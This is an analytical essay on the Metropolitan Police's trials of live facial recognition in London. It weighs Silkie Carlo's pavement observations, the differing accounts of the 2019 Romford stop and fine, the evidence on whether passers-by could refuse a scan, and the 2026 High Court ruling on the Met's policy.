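# Silkie Carlo's Street Observation of Police Facial Recognition in London, and the Romford Fine of 2019

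## How police scan faces in the street, and how Carlo watched them do it

In live facial recognition (LFR), police use cameras to scan every passing face and software to compare each one immediately with a list of people they are looking for. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, first tried LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 and has used it as an ordinary policing tool since early 2020.

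Silkie Carlo has campaigned against police use of LFR for most of that time. She directs Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that publishes research on surveillance, briefs members of Parliament and goes to court. She and her colleagues stand near the police cameras with leaflets and placards and record what officers do. Their best-known recording comes from Romford, in east London, where on 31 January 2019 police stopped a man who had covered his face and fined him £90. Carlo argues from these observations that LFR is coercive and inaccurate. How well the observations support her claims depends a good deal on how a police operation with LFR (a deployment) works and how much of it anyone can see from the pavement.

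### From watchlist to identity check

Fussey and Murray (2019), two academics at the University of Essex, give the fullest account of the early deployments in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, usually called the Essex report.

Police first compile a watchlist, the set of images that the system compares with passing faces. In the London trials, officers did this manually, and it was slow. They took names from the Met's database of arrest warrants, which holds no pictures, and searched other systems for custody photographs, sometimes taking screenshots and cropping them. Some entries were out of date before the cameras were switched on.

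Officers set up two cameras, on poles at Stratford and on the roof of a van in Soho and Romford. The software finds each face in the picture, turns its features into a set of numbers, and compares those numbers with the ones for every image on the watchlist. Each comparison gives a similarity score between zero and one, and the system raises an alert when a score reaches the threshold. The Met set the threshold at 0.55 in all six trials that the Essex researchers observed. A score of 0.55 does not mean a 55 per cent chance that the two images show the same person. Lowering the threshold produces more alerts, including more false ones.

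The alert goes to a control room, usually inside the van, where an officer compares the camera image with the watchlist image and judges whether they show the same person. This step is known as adjudication. A human does it partly because the Data Protection Act 2018 forbids significant decisions about a person by automated processing alone, unless another law allows them. If the officer accepts the alert, a description goes out by radio to colleagues on foot; otherwise, nothing further happens. These descriptions could be vague. At Romford, on the coldest day of the winter, one team had to look for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood.

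At Stratford, those colleagues waited directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a matched person walked past them within seconds and the officer at the screen had almost no time to think. Teams placed further back gave that officer longer but were more likely to lose the person in the crowd.

When officers stopped someone, they were to explain that a trial was under way, hand over a leaflet, say that the person had set off an alert, and ask for a name. Most people showed an identity document. If someone did not, officers could use a mobile fingerprint scanner, and anyone who refused the scan risked being arrested and taken to a police station.

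Earlier trials had used tablets that barely worked, but at Romford officers carried phone-sized devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The devices applied no threshold, so they showed a ranked list of candidates that included some who scored below 0.55. Officers could also photograph someone in the street and check the picture against the watchlist without using the van's cameras.

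The main steps have changed little since. Holgate and Farbey (2026) described much the same process in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, their ruling on a High Court challenge that Carlo helped to bring. They added that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who match nobody and blurs their faces on officers' screens. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the Met won the case on both grounds.

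People approaching the cameras are supposed to learn about them from signboards and from uniformed officers with leaflets. At nearly every trial the Essex researchers attended, the boards stood outside the cameras' view, so pedestrians could in principle read one before walking into range, though they had only a few seconds to do so. On the morning of 17 December 2018, at Cambridge Circus in Soho, the van was unmarked, and people had already passed through the cameras' view by the time they reached the sign.

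Accounts differ on how often officers handed out leaflets. Fussey and Murray report that officers did so regularly, and that the Met printed 1,400 leaflets for the second Stratford trial. Couchman (2018), who attended the first Stratford trial for the civil liberties group Liberty, reports in *Not a fool-proof system* that she saw two small posters, both below eye level, and one leaflet, which officers gave to a man they had just stopped by mistake. The accounts may differ partly because the observers were standing in different places.

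### The ten trials and what followed

The Met ran ten trials between August 2016 and February 2019, nine in London and one at the docks in Hull, where it was helping Humberside Police. When Fussey and Murray interviewed Carlo on 5 March 2019, she said that her side had been at every deployment since the trial was announced, apart from the first at Stratford, and had stayed "beginning to end handing out leaflets, talking to people". The table compares her statement with the Essex researchers' own attendance. Its dates, watchlist sizes and alert counts come from the researchers.

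| Trial | Date | Watchlist | Alerts | Carlo or her group, by her account | Essex researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival | 28–29 August 2016 | 266 | 1 | No | No |
| Notting Hill Carnival | 27–28 August 2017 | 528 | 96 | Yes (Carlo, then at Liberty) | No |
| Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | 12 November 2017 | 42 | 7 | Unclear | No |
| Hull docks | 13–14 June 2018 | 144 | 0 | Unclear | No |
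| Stratford | 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Stratford | 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Soho | 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Soho | 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Romford | 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Romford | 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 | Yes | Yes |

Two entries are unclear because Carlo, in unprepared remarks, named the Carnival, Stratford, Leicester Square and Romford but not Whitehall or Hull. Fussey and Murray say more cautiously that Liberty and Big Brother Watch were on the streets at "almost all deployments".

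Carlo's visit to the 2017 Carnival also differed from her other observations because she was a guest of the police. In *Lifting The Lid On The Met's Notting Hill Facial Recognition Operation*, Carlo (2017) writes that she asked the project's leaders whether Liberty could see the system at work, and they agreed. A Met press officer, quoted in Identity Week's *UK police deny false face recognition arrest claim*, said that Liberty "were invited". On Monday 28 August, Carlo watched the screen for less than ten minutes and saw two of that weekend's 96 alerts, both of which had matched a woman with a wanted man. The project's leaders also told her how many false alerts there had been the day before, which an observer on the pavement would not be told.

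On 24 January 2020 the Met said it would start using LFR operationally "within a month", according to The Canary's *Met police roll out of facial recognition cameras is a serious threat* (2020), in which Carlo called the decision a "breathtaking assault on our rights". Use has since grown. Arab News' *UK's mass facial-recognition roll-out alarms rights groups* counted around 100 deployments by UK police in part of 2025, against ten between 2016 and 2019, though the ten are the Met's trials alone and South Wales Police was running its own in those years. Big Brother Watch said in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025) that the cameras had scanned more than three million people in London in a year.

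Attendance has not kept pace with deployments. By October 2026, Big Brother Watch said on its campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition*, that it had attended "dozens" of London deployments, going when someone tipped it off. Its observations are no longer close to a full record, and tip-offs do not produce a random sample. The vans may also matter less in future as police install fixed cameras, which give campaigners no van to stand beside. Croydon has had fixed LFR cameras since 2025, and in June Liberty (2026) was responding to a Met plan for more of them across London.

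### The view from the pavement

Big Brother Watch says it attends deployments to demonstrate, hand out leaflets and watch the police, so that it can "record and intervene". In Computer Weekly's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition technology for ninth time*, Griff Ferris, then its legal and policy officer, said the group had come to Romford to protest and to inform the public. The people gathering the evidence were therefore also campaigning, and they had a legal case to win. Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over "dangerously authoritarian" facial recognition cameras* reports that Big Brother Watch and the peer Baroness Jones had vowed to take the Met to court if it went on using live facial recognition. This doesn't make their observations untrue, but it gives them a reason to remember and publish the bad stops rather than the long periods when little happened. The second Stratford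 trial, for example, lasted ten hours and produced one alert.

Observers standing near the van had a good view of police conduct, including how many officers surrounded a person, whether they used force, and what they said. They could also see where the signs were. Carlo wrote in Time in May 2019 that she and her colleagues counted about 20 plainclothes officers at Romford, some of whom stayed near the campaigners to see how people responded to the leaflets. She made small talk with the officers, and some admitted that their task was to stop people who avoided the cameras. She also describes watching one of them radio uniformed colleagues to stop the man whom police later fined, which someone looking only at the screens in the van would have missed.

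The campaigners also heard what passers-by thought. Carlo told Fussey and Murray that she could count on one hand the people she had met who really understood the technology, and she may well be right. Ferris called reactions mixed, with many people stopping to say that they disliked what the police were doing. But people who stop to talk to protesters are not a cross-section of the public, so a survey is better evidence of whether people objected. In a London Policing Ethics Panel survey of 1,092 people, which Fussey and Murray cite, 57 per cent found police use of LFR acceptable, though fewer than half of those under 40 did.

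A bystander cannot see most of how the system works, including who is on the watchlist and how high a score was. Alerts that officers reject leave no trace outside the van, and officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed. A bystander also cannot reliably tell whether a stop began with an alert from the van, a photograph on a handheld device or an officer's own suspicion, and the officer may not explain which. Police made eight arrests during the Romford deployment of 31 January, and all of them could have looked to a bystander like facial recognition arrests. By the Essex count, only two followed an alert from the van's cameras (the Met said three). Two others were of suspected shoplifters whom security guards had caught in a shopping centre beyond the cameras' range.

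Even an invited observer could miss mistaken stops. At the first Stratford trial, Couchman knew when an alert came up on the computer and heard officers discuss it, but she reported only one mistaken stop, while Fussey and Murray record four that day.

The Essex study was based on much wider access. Fussey, a sociologist, watched six trials from start to finish, mostly from the control room, and also spent time with the officers on the street. He attended the briefings and debriefings. Murray, a human rights lawyer, led the legal analysis, using documents the Met supplied. A public research council paid for the work. The Met saw a draft but chose not to use its right of reply.

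The Essex researchers also had a limited view. They arrived after the fourth trial, so they could say little about why the Met had begun. They could not see the street while they were watching the control room, so for some stops, including several at Romford, they relied on what officers told them or on video they saw later. For other events they relied on Carlo, whom they interviewed, quote at length and thank in the acknowledgements. Where the Essex report agrees with Big Brother Watch about an event, then, it is independent evidence only if Fussey saw the event himself rather than hearing about it from Carlo.

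The campaigners changed the scene they were recording. By Carlo's account, the man at Romford pulled his jumper over his chin after seeing her group's placards. He told Computer Weekly that another member of the public had warned him about the trial. Either way, he covered his face because someone had told him about the cameras, and Big Brother Watch had come to tell people about them. The police still chose to stop him. But placards probably lead more people to cover their faces, so the number of such stops that campaigners witness cannot show how often they happen when no campaigners are there.

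Publicity may have reduced the number of alerts. Some officers blamed it for there being only one alert at the second Stratford trial, and one complained that by the afternoon the whole neighbourhood knew. They meant the Met's own leaflets and online notices as well as local social media. Big Brother Watch's leaflets would presumably have had the same effect.

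## Romford, 31 January 2019: the accounts of the man who was fined

The ninth of the Met's ten trials took place on a Thursday in South Street, outside Romford station. Couchman, there for Liberty, complained to Computer Weekly that the Met had issued its press statement only at 4pm the day before. The Met said in the local paper, the Romford Recorder, that it had invited people with varying views of the technology, and that anyone who declined a scan would "not necessarily be viewed as suspicious", though officers would use their judgement. Campaigners from Liberty and Big Brother Watch were watching, and a crew from BBC Click, the BBC's technology programme, was filming, when officers stopped a man who had covered his face.

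### From the covered face to the fine

According to Thompson (2019), in *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial*, the man gave the BBC and Computer Weekly the same account of a passer-by's warning. He covered the lower half of his face and kept walking. He explained to Computer Weekly, "I don't want my face on anything – I'm not a criminal." In The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera*, published that day, Carlo said the man "put his head down and walked past" and that nothing about him was suspicious.

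Carlo told The Independent that a plainclothes officer followed the man and that a group of officers then pulled him aside. The man told the BBC that an officer called him over "as soon as I've done that", meaning covered his face. The police said he was acting suspiciously but did not say what he had done. None of the accounts mentions anything suspicious except the covered face, and officers' instructions allowed them to check people who avoided the cameras. They almost certainly stopped him because he covered his face.

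Only Carlo reports that officers then demanded identification and that the man gave it to them. An officer also photographed him. The best evidence for this comes from Fussey and Murray, one of whom watched unreleased media footage. Early in the encounter, an officer points a handheld device at the man and mentions that he is taking a photograph as he presses the shutter. The two have no meaningful conversation about it, and the man gives no sign of agreeing. The device compared his face with the watchlist, minutes after he had covered it to avoid a police face search, and found no match.

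Fussey and Murray do not say when the result came back. If it came back promptly, most of the argument happened after the officers knew that he was not on the watchlist.

The BBC film shows part of the argument. In the exchange that Thompson quotes, the man asks the officers how they would like it if "someone grabbed your shoulder", and one of them answers, "Calm yourself down or you're going in handcuffs." Carlo told the Romford Recorder that he had also said, "This is England, I don't want to be filmed." He also swore, but the published accounts do not establish whether he did so before or after the warning about handcuffs, so it is hard to say who escalated the argument. Police then gave him a £90 penalty notice for disorder, and he walked away to tell a BBC reporter about it.

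### Where the accounts differ

| Account | What covered his face | How the argument went | Reason given for the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother Watch's tweet, 31 January, in The Canary | Jacket | Police surrounded him and he "got annoyed" | "A supposed public order offence" |
| Carlo to The Independent, 31 January | Jumper | Officers were "accusatory and aggressive"; he swore at them | Swearing |
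| The man to Computer Weekly | Not specified | He swore | Swearing |
| Police statement to the press | Not mentioned | He "became aggressive and made threats towards officers" | His conduct after the stop |
| Carlo to Fussey and Murray, 5 March | Scarf | Police goaded him; he swore, "apparently" | Public order |
| BBC film, as Thompson describes it | Hat and jacket | An officer threatened him with handcuffs | Disorderly behaviour |
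| Unreleased footage, as Fussey and Murray describe it | Not specified | An escalating confrontation | No view taken |

The clothing is the least important difference. The Register's *Let's check in with our friends in England and, oh good* (2019) describes the man in the film as wearing a baseball cap and pulling up a fleece. People might easily call a fleece a jumper or a jacket, but not a scarf, the word Carlo used in an interview five weeks later. In that interview she also described a young man at Leicester Square whom police had checked after he put a scarf over his face in the cold, and she may have mixed up the two incidents. The slip is small, but it is a reason to prefer what she said on the day to what she remembered in March.

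Her accounts of the swearing are harder to reconcile. On the day, she told The Independent that the man had told officers to "p*** off" and that they had fined him for swearing. Gizmodo also reported her saying that he used those words. In March she told the Essex researchers, "I didn't hear it, but apparently he did." So in January she was probably repeating what someone nearby had told her, although neither outlet presented it as second-hand. The man himself admitted swearing, but Carlo's other statements about the stop may also mix what she saw with what colleagues told her, and readers cannot always tell which is which.

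Big Brother Watch left the swearing out of its own publications. Its *At Met Police facial recognition trial in Romford people stopped and searched* (2019) says the man "got agitated after being surrounded by police". Its *Police fine man £90 after stopping him for covering his face* (2019), which came out with the film in May, says he "protested". The group still had the May wording on its campaign page, beside the video, in October 2026. Neither version is false, but both omit that the man himself thought he had been fined for swearing.

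The Met told several newspapers that the man had made threats. Neither he nor Carlo mentions any, and in the lines from the film that the press quoted, only the officer makes a threat. When Fussey and Murray asked the Met about the incident, commanding officers watched the video from officers' body-worn cameras before replying. In the researchers' summary of that reply, the man became "aggressive and abusive". Abuse is a lesser accusation than threats, and it fits the man's own account. The researchers may simply have paraphrased the accusation differently, and the man may have said something threatening that the BBC did not broadcast. Without the body-worn video, which would be the best evidence, the claim that he made threats rests on the word of the police, although his swearing is well established.

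Fussey and Murray's description of an "escalating confrontation" also counts against the mildest account, in which the man only "got annoyed". But the phrase applies to the police as well as the man, and Fussey and Murray declined to judge whether the police had responded properly. They asked how far the trial itself had created the conflict, and whether officers should have taken that into account when deciding what to do. That is a fair question, because the police fined the man for his behaviour during a stop that they had started and that turned up nothing against him.

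### How many witnesses there really were

The story appeared in many places, but it is less well supported than that can suggest, because the reports described here all trace back to one small group of people on the pavement. Fussey and Murray call the first national report, in The Independent, an almost word-for-word repeat of what the campaigners had said on Twitter. That is a little unfair, because the paper also interviewed Carlo and printed the police statement, but they are right that its description of the stop came from the same observers and so cannot confirm their account. The next day Big Brother Watch published a statement under The Independent's name, with Carlo's words exactly as the paper had edited them, including the ellipsis. The Romford Recorder and Gizmodo had also spoken to Carlo.

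The police account also comes from a single press office statement. The Independent, the Romford Recorder, Gizmodo and Thompson all carry the same sentence from it about aggression and threats.

The man's own words and the film are therefore better evidence than the number of articles. He had no campaign to promote, and he volunteered the detail least favourable to him. The Romford Recorder did not know who he was and printed an appeal for him to get in touch, so at least one paper that reported the fine had not heard his side.

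The BBC's Click film about the trials came out in mid-May, three and a half months after the stop. The film's page, *Could facial recognition cut crime?*, describes the subject as the public's reaction when police took their scanner van onto the streets of east London. Thompson reports that Ivan Balhatchet, who led the Met's facial recognition work, told the programme that senior managers thought it would be "neglectful" not to try the technology. Carlo also speaks in the film, according to Big Brother Watch's *Metropolitan Police facial recognition* (2019). The clip of the stop probably spread further because it appeared in the week that San Francisco voted to ban police use of facial recognition, and a week before a Cardiff court was due to hear a challenge to South Wales Police.

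Unlike the newspaper reports, the film does not depend on Carlo's memory. But it is an edited programme, and it may not be a separate source from the footage that the Essex researcher saw. Fussey and Murray were writing in April 2019, before the broadcast, so the "unreleased" footage could well be the BBC's own. Both descriptions would then rest on one crew's pictures, though the researcher would have seen more of them than viewers did. The extra material may have included the photograph, the detail that adds most to Carlo's story and one that Carlo did not mention in her statements to the press that day.

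### What the £90 was for

A penalty notice for disorder lets a person pay a fixed sum instead of facing prosecution for a minor offence. Under the Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001, a police officer can give one to an adult if the officer has reason to believe that the person has committed one of a list of offences. The person then has 21 days to pay or ask for a trial. Paying ends the matter and is not a conviction or an admission of guilt. Someone who asks for a trial may be prosecuted, in which case magistrates test the police account. If the person does neither, the sum rises by half, in this case to £135, and a court can collect it as a fine.

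The notice is evidence of what an officer believed. A court examines that belief only if the recipient asks for a trial. Asking for one risks a conviction over a £90 fine, so many people would pay even if they thought the officer was wrong.

The press reports call the offence "disorderly behaviour" or a "public order" offence. It was most likely the offence in section 5 of the Public Order Act 1986, which covers threatening, abusive or disorderly behaviour near someone whom it is likely to harass, alarm or distress. If so, the disagreement about threats matters, because a notice given only for swearing at officers would have been open to challenge, and one given for threats much less so. In *Harvey v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2011), the High Court overturned the section 5 conviction of a man who had sworn while police were searching him, because the prosecution had no evidence that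 his words were likely to have distressed anyone. The ruling did not make it lawful to swear at police in all circumstances.

The press coverage, Fussey and Murray's account and Big Brother Watch's pages do not mention a later challenge to the notice or record whether the man paid. If he had contested it and won, Big Brother Watch would have had good reason to say so next to the video.

Police stopped the man because he had covered his face, then fined him because he argued and swore during the stop. Covering one's face in the street was not in itself an offence, and neither the police nor the man said he was fined for it. Many people nevertheless remember him as having been fined for covering his face, and HuffPost wrote in May 2019 that he was fined "for masking his face". Big Brother Watch's May headline gives the correct order, with the words "after stopping him for covering his face".

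The looser version is right that he would have kept his £90 if he had let the cameras scan him. The Register went further and suggested that police fined him for disorder because they "couldn't nab him for anything else". That is a guess about motive. The descriptions of the footage don't confirm it, although the failed watchlist check is consistent with it.

### Eight arrests and an early finish

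Police arrested eight people that day, but the man was not among them. Fussey and Murray counted two arrests that followed alerts from the van and two arrests of the suspected shoplifters. An officer checked the suspected shoplifters against the watchlist with a handheld device and found no match.

The other four arrests all began with someone avoiding the cameras. At 10.20 in the morning, an officer noticed a person using a hood to hide their face as they passed the van, and checked them with a handheld device. It found a match, and the person was wanted for a serious offence. Later, two people reportedly walked past the information boards and immediately ran down a side street, where officers chased, stopped and searched them. Officers also searched someone else who had avoided the van. They arrested all three for drug offences, though the Met had come to Romford to tackle violence.

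The hooded suspect is the best case for the police view that hiding from the cameras can be grounds for suspicion. The officer noticed the suspect's covered face, took a photograph, compared it with the watchlist and found that the person was wanted. A colleague checked the man who was fined in much the same way but found no match. A list of arrests cannot show how often such checks succeed, because it leaves out the people whom police stopped and let go. Campaigners told The Independent that officers had stopped one such person, a student, for pulling up a hood. Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly about another, a man whom police had stopped for covering his face.

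The Met credited three of the eight arrests to the technology, one more than the Essex researchers did. The handheld match might account for the difference, since the technology produced it but the van's cameras did not, but a 15-year-old boy is a more likely explanation. Computer Weekly reports that he was one of the Met's three and that police later released him without further action. Fussey and Murray record that the cameras correctly matched a 15-year-old who was no longer wanted, and they list no arrest. If police arrested him before they learned that the watchlist was out of date, the Met had a third arrest that the researchers did not count. This inference would also explain how both sides reached eight, since the list in The Independent includes the boy and two drug arrests, while the researchers leave him out and list three drug arrests. It would also mean that the BBC was wrong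 to report, as Thompson says it did, that the cameras had led police to three wanted criminals that day.

The Met had planned to run the cameras for about eight hours to test how well the system worked. It stopped early, at around 4.30pm, because too few officers were left. According to Fussey and Murray, the missing officers were dealing with the arrests of people who had refused to walk past the cameras.

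## Whether people could refuse: observation as evidence of coercion

Carlo argues that LFR is coercive because police scan people who have had no real notice of it, and people who try to decline attract suspicion. She concludes that the choice police describe, to walk past the cameras or not, is not free. She told Fussey and Murray in an interview that there was "no meaningful consent process whatsoever" and that "you certainly can't withdraw consent".

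Police do not need a pedestrian's permission to look at them in the street, so it isn't obvious that consent is the right standard. The Met made consent relevant by classing LFR as overt surveillance, like CCTV. The government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice calls for "surveillance by consent", which operators may not assume they have. Under the code, this is the informed consent of the community, a looser standard than asking every passer-by. The Met raised the standard by calling its deployments trials, because researchers normally ask each participant for consent. The London Policing Ethics Panel argued in 2018 that research ethics should govern the trials as far as they resembled field research, and Fussey and Murray found the argument compelling. They wrote that meaningful consent requires information, a clear alternative, and freedom to choose that alternative without fear of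 a penalty.

Penalties matter most to Carlo's claim because coercion depends mainly on what happens to people who refuse. Someone who walks past a sign without reading it has not consented, but nobody has forced them to do anything.

### Notice

The evidence on notice is mixed. Fussey and Murray saw uniformed officers hand out leaflets, explain the trials at length and patiently calm confrontations. But people usually had only seconds between passing a sign and reaching the cameras. The signs in Soho were close to the ground and easy to miss, and Leicester Square was full of distractions.

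The Stratford leaflets gave less detail about the purpose of the operation and whom police were looking for than those for the 2017 Carnival. The Met restored some of that detail for Soho, then went back to the Stratford version for Romford. Readers could email questions, but officers said few did. Fussey and Murray suggested adding a web address, and a later Met leaflet has one, along with an explanation of what happens after an alert.

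Carlo's own evidence suggests that some people did see the signs. She told the researchers that people would look at one and say "That's good" or "That's bad". She complained that hardly any of them understood what the system did with their faces. That is a fair complaint, but no sign could explain biometric processing to someone a few steps from the camera, so it is an objection to scanning pedestrians at all, however well police place their signs.

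Under the Met's current policy, adopted in September 2024, officers should announce deployments in advance on the force's website, except in urgent cases or where intelligence is sensitive. They must also put signs, or something equivalent, outside the area the cameras scan. In a witness statement to the High Court in November 2025, Carlo still complained that the signs were inadequate and that social media notices did not make clear where the cameras would be.

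### A way round the cameras

How easily people could avoid a scan varied widely. At Romford they only had to cross the street, and at Leicester Square they could use another entrance. At Stratford, where the cameras covered a route to the Westfield shopping centre, the shortest detour added 18 minutes on foot, unless people paid to go through the Underground ticket barriers. Carlo's claim that people had no real choice is much stronger for Stratford than for Romford.

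Even at Romford, though, people had to know that crossing the street would work. Neither the signs nor the leaflets showed the cameras' range, and Fussey and Murray cite research showing that people tend to overestimate police technology. Someone who wanted to refuse could reasonably have thought that covering their face was the only way.

The same problem now arises on the London Underground, where British Transport Police began trialling LFR in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *London Underground is trialing live face scanning from today*, the force promised clear signs and "alternative routes". How real a choice those routes offer will depend on whether they are more like the crossing at Romford or the detour at Stratford.

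### What officers were told about people who avoided the cameras

The best evidence for Carlo's claim about suspicion comes from the police briefings, which the Essex researchers attended. At the second Stratford trial, in July 2018, briefers told officers that turning round and refusing to pass the cameras was "not an indicator of suspicion" in itself, because people had a right to privacy. In the same briefing, they then presented people turning round as proof that LFR was working as a "crime disruption strategy". This would make sense only if those people were involved in crime, so officers could take turning round as a reason to stop someone.

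The instruction before the Soho trials in December was plainer. Officers were to consider stopping people who avoided the cameras "intentionally", and it was up to them to decide what counted as intentional and how suspicious it was. The Romford briefing emphasised discretion more and no longer mentioned intention. Officers could consider an identity check if they felt the behaviour was suspicious, and they now had working handheld devices for doing so. Within about six months, the Met had gone from describing avoidance as part of a right to privacy to giving officers a quick way to check people who tried it.

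It is less clear how officers applied the Soho instruction. In a debriefing soon after the trials, police told the researchers that they had not stopped anyone for avoiding the cameras. Carlo says her group saw officers at Leicester Square check the identity of a young man who had put a scarf over his face because it was cold, and that the check made him late for work. At least one other campaigner reported similar stops in Soho. Fussey and Murray suggest that police may not have gathered all their information before the debriefing, but they do not resolve the disagreement.

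Both accounts could also be true. A man keeping out the cold was not trying to avoid the cameras, and officers who believed him might not have counted him as avoiding them. Carlo's later confusion over what the man at Romford was wearing calls for some caution about the details, but a stop like the one she describes probably did happen. If so, it is a slightly odd example of punishing refusal, since by her account the young man had not refused anything. It suggests that people could prompt a check without knowing there was anything to refuse.

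The police have a serious case for discretion. A flat rule against stopping people who avoid the cameras would show anyone on the watchlist how to get past them, and the hooded suspect officers caught at Romford might have walked away. Officers told Fussey and Murray that they relied on experience to distinguish suspicious avoidance from ordinary avoidance. The researchers add that critics of policing by algorithm usually want officers to keep their discretion as a check on the algorithm.

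But avoiding the cameras is a useful clue only if innocent people seldom do it, and plenty of innocent people dislike being scanned. Police reported no stops of people avoiding the cameras in Leicester Square, one of London's busiest places in the weeks before Christmas, but they arrested four such people in much quieter Romford. Fussey and Murray thought this strongly suggested that officers were using discretion differently in the two places. They also argued that police cannot treat avoidance as suspicious and still claim to have people's informed consent.

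Neither the researchers nor the campaigners say how many people crossed the road or turned back without trouble. Their observations show that refusing could lead to a stop, but not how likely that was.

In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), the High Court held that people generally have no legal duty to answer a police officer's questions. A person can often walk away from an officer who only wants to talk, although few people would feel sure of that with several officers around them. At Romford, the officer photographed the man without waiting for his agreement.

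According to Carlo, officers continued to stop people with covered faces after the trials. In her November 2025 statement, which Holgate and Farbey quote, she said she had seen this several times, most recently, she believed, at London Bridge in February 2024. When she asked the officer there why he had tried to stop a passer-by, she said, he accepted that people were legally entitled to cover their faces but called it "suspicious activity" that entitled him to try to stop and question the person. This is one campaigner's memory of a conversation 21 months earlier, but it closely matches what the Essex researchers heard in the briefings.

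The Met's public position on avoiding the cameras is hard to find. Its facial recognition page had no rule on this in November 2026, and neither do the parts of the 2024 policy on notice and stops that Holgate and Farbey quote. Under those parts, an alert should not by itself be enough for officers to arrest, search or detain someone, so it would be strange if a covered face alone were enough. The page also still described an annual review of the policy that was due to produce new documents by March 2026, with the existing ones in force until then.

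### The High Court case

Carlo and Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the cameras had misidentified, sued the Met in May 2024 over its facial recognition policy. The Met obtained a pause in the case while it reviewed the policy. After it published a new policy in September, Carlo and Thompson challenged that instead. They dropped their original claims in a settlement that included a payment to Thompson.

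In a Big Brother Watch statement after the judgment, Carlo said that the legal challenge had "already led to a change" in the Met's policy. The Met accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear. According to Big Brother Watch, the new policy no longer lets police list people merely as "victims" or "associates" of someone else on the watchlist. But the judges noted that the Met had decided on a review in March 2024, two months before the claim, so the lawsuit may not be the only reason for the change.

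In court, Carlo and Thompson argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use LFR. They accepted that the force had the power to use it, and did not argue that its use was disproportionate. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with privacy, free expression or peaceful assembly only if the law allows it, and the rules must be clear enough for people to foresee how police will use them. A policy fails this test if its scope depends in practice on the will of the officers applying it.

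The policy allows LFR in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important infrastructure, and where police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be nearby. The dispute was mostly about crime hotspots. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research instructed by the claimants, first estimated that hotspots and the routes to them covered 85 per cent of London. He later reduced this to 62 per cent by counting only roads and paths. According to the Met, 7.6 per cent of London was both in a crime hotspot and usable for LFR.

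The judges thought that none of this helped, because how much of a city a policy covers does not determine whether it is arbitrary. They refused to admit Utley's reports or a statement in which Lindsey Chiswick, the Met director responsible for LFR, had replied to him and to Carlo. They compared the exchange to a game of ping pong and criticised both sides for it. On 21 April 2026 they dismissed the claim, finding that the policy's rules on why, where and for whom police could use LFR, together with a compulsory assessment of proportionality, left no room for arbitrary decisions.

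Carlo had also told the court that she refused by staying at home. She belonged to a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's Coronation, but she decided not to go when the Met announced that it would use LFR there. She avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and campaigners standing beside a van cannot observe it because the people affected are not there. Carlo's evidence shows that it happened to one committed opponent of LFR, but not how many other people stay away.

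The Met accepted that both claimants could sue as victims under the Convention. The policy already required senior officers to consider whether LFR would deter people from protesting, and the judges regarded this as an effective safeguard. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, wanted police to meet a higher standard of justification before using LFR at protests. The judges said its concerns might be important but were outside the question before them.

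The judges treated much of Carlo's evidence in the same way. They accepted that she had "accumulated a great deal of knowledge" about how LFR worked in London, but she was not an independent expert, and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes her as having taken the role of an advocate. They ruled out most of her first statement as opinion and refused to admit two later ones, one of which contained her complaints about signs and her account of the officer at London Bridge. They excluded that account, without finding it untrue, because it concerned how officers applied the policy, and the claim concerned only the policy's contents.

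For the same reason, the judgment does not settle what happened at Romford. The 2024 policy did not exist then, and Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would have found the trials unlawful, partly because the Met had published no clear guidance on when it would use LFR. In the closest ruling for that period, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Holgate and Farbey decided that the Met's new policy had fixed those faults, but not whether officers had put improper pressure on people in the street, in 2019 or later.

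The Met's Commissioner, Mark Rowley, nevertheless called the ruling a "significant and important victory for public safety", according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. The victory was on a smaller point, the clarity of a policy document. Page, writing for the legal blog Inforrm, points out that the court did not consider whether the Met's use of LFR was necessary and declined to speculate about permanent cameras. Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. No decision on it appears to have been published by early December 2026.

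### Lamp posts, a march and handheld cameras

The Met has since made LFR harder to notice. The force explained in *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* that cameras on lamp posts let officers run deployments without a van. The Croydon pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Computer Weekly reports that the Met plans to have similar cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 and to switch them on only during deployments with officers present.

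That limit matters, but people walking past a lamp post cannot tell whether its camera is on. A marked van is easier to spot, so without one they depend more on signs and officers. If police use several cameras in neighbouring streets at once, they could also cover the kind of side entrances that let people avoid the cameras at Leicester Square in 2018.

In May 2026, less than a month after the judgment, police used LFR at an anti-immigration march in central London. It was the first use at a protest, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), and civil liberties groups and protest organisers objected. Because a march happens once, someone who stays away to avoid the cameras loses the chance to take part, whereas a shopper can come back another day.

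In November the Met began a six-month pilot of what it calls operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for a match. The plan had become public in February, when the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, confirmed it under questioning from the Green politician Zoë Garbett. At the time the Met still said on its website that it did not use the technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026).

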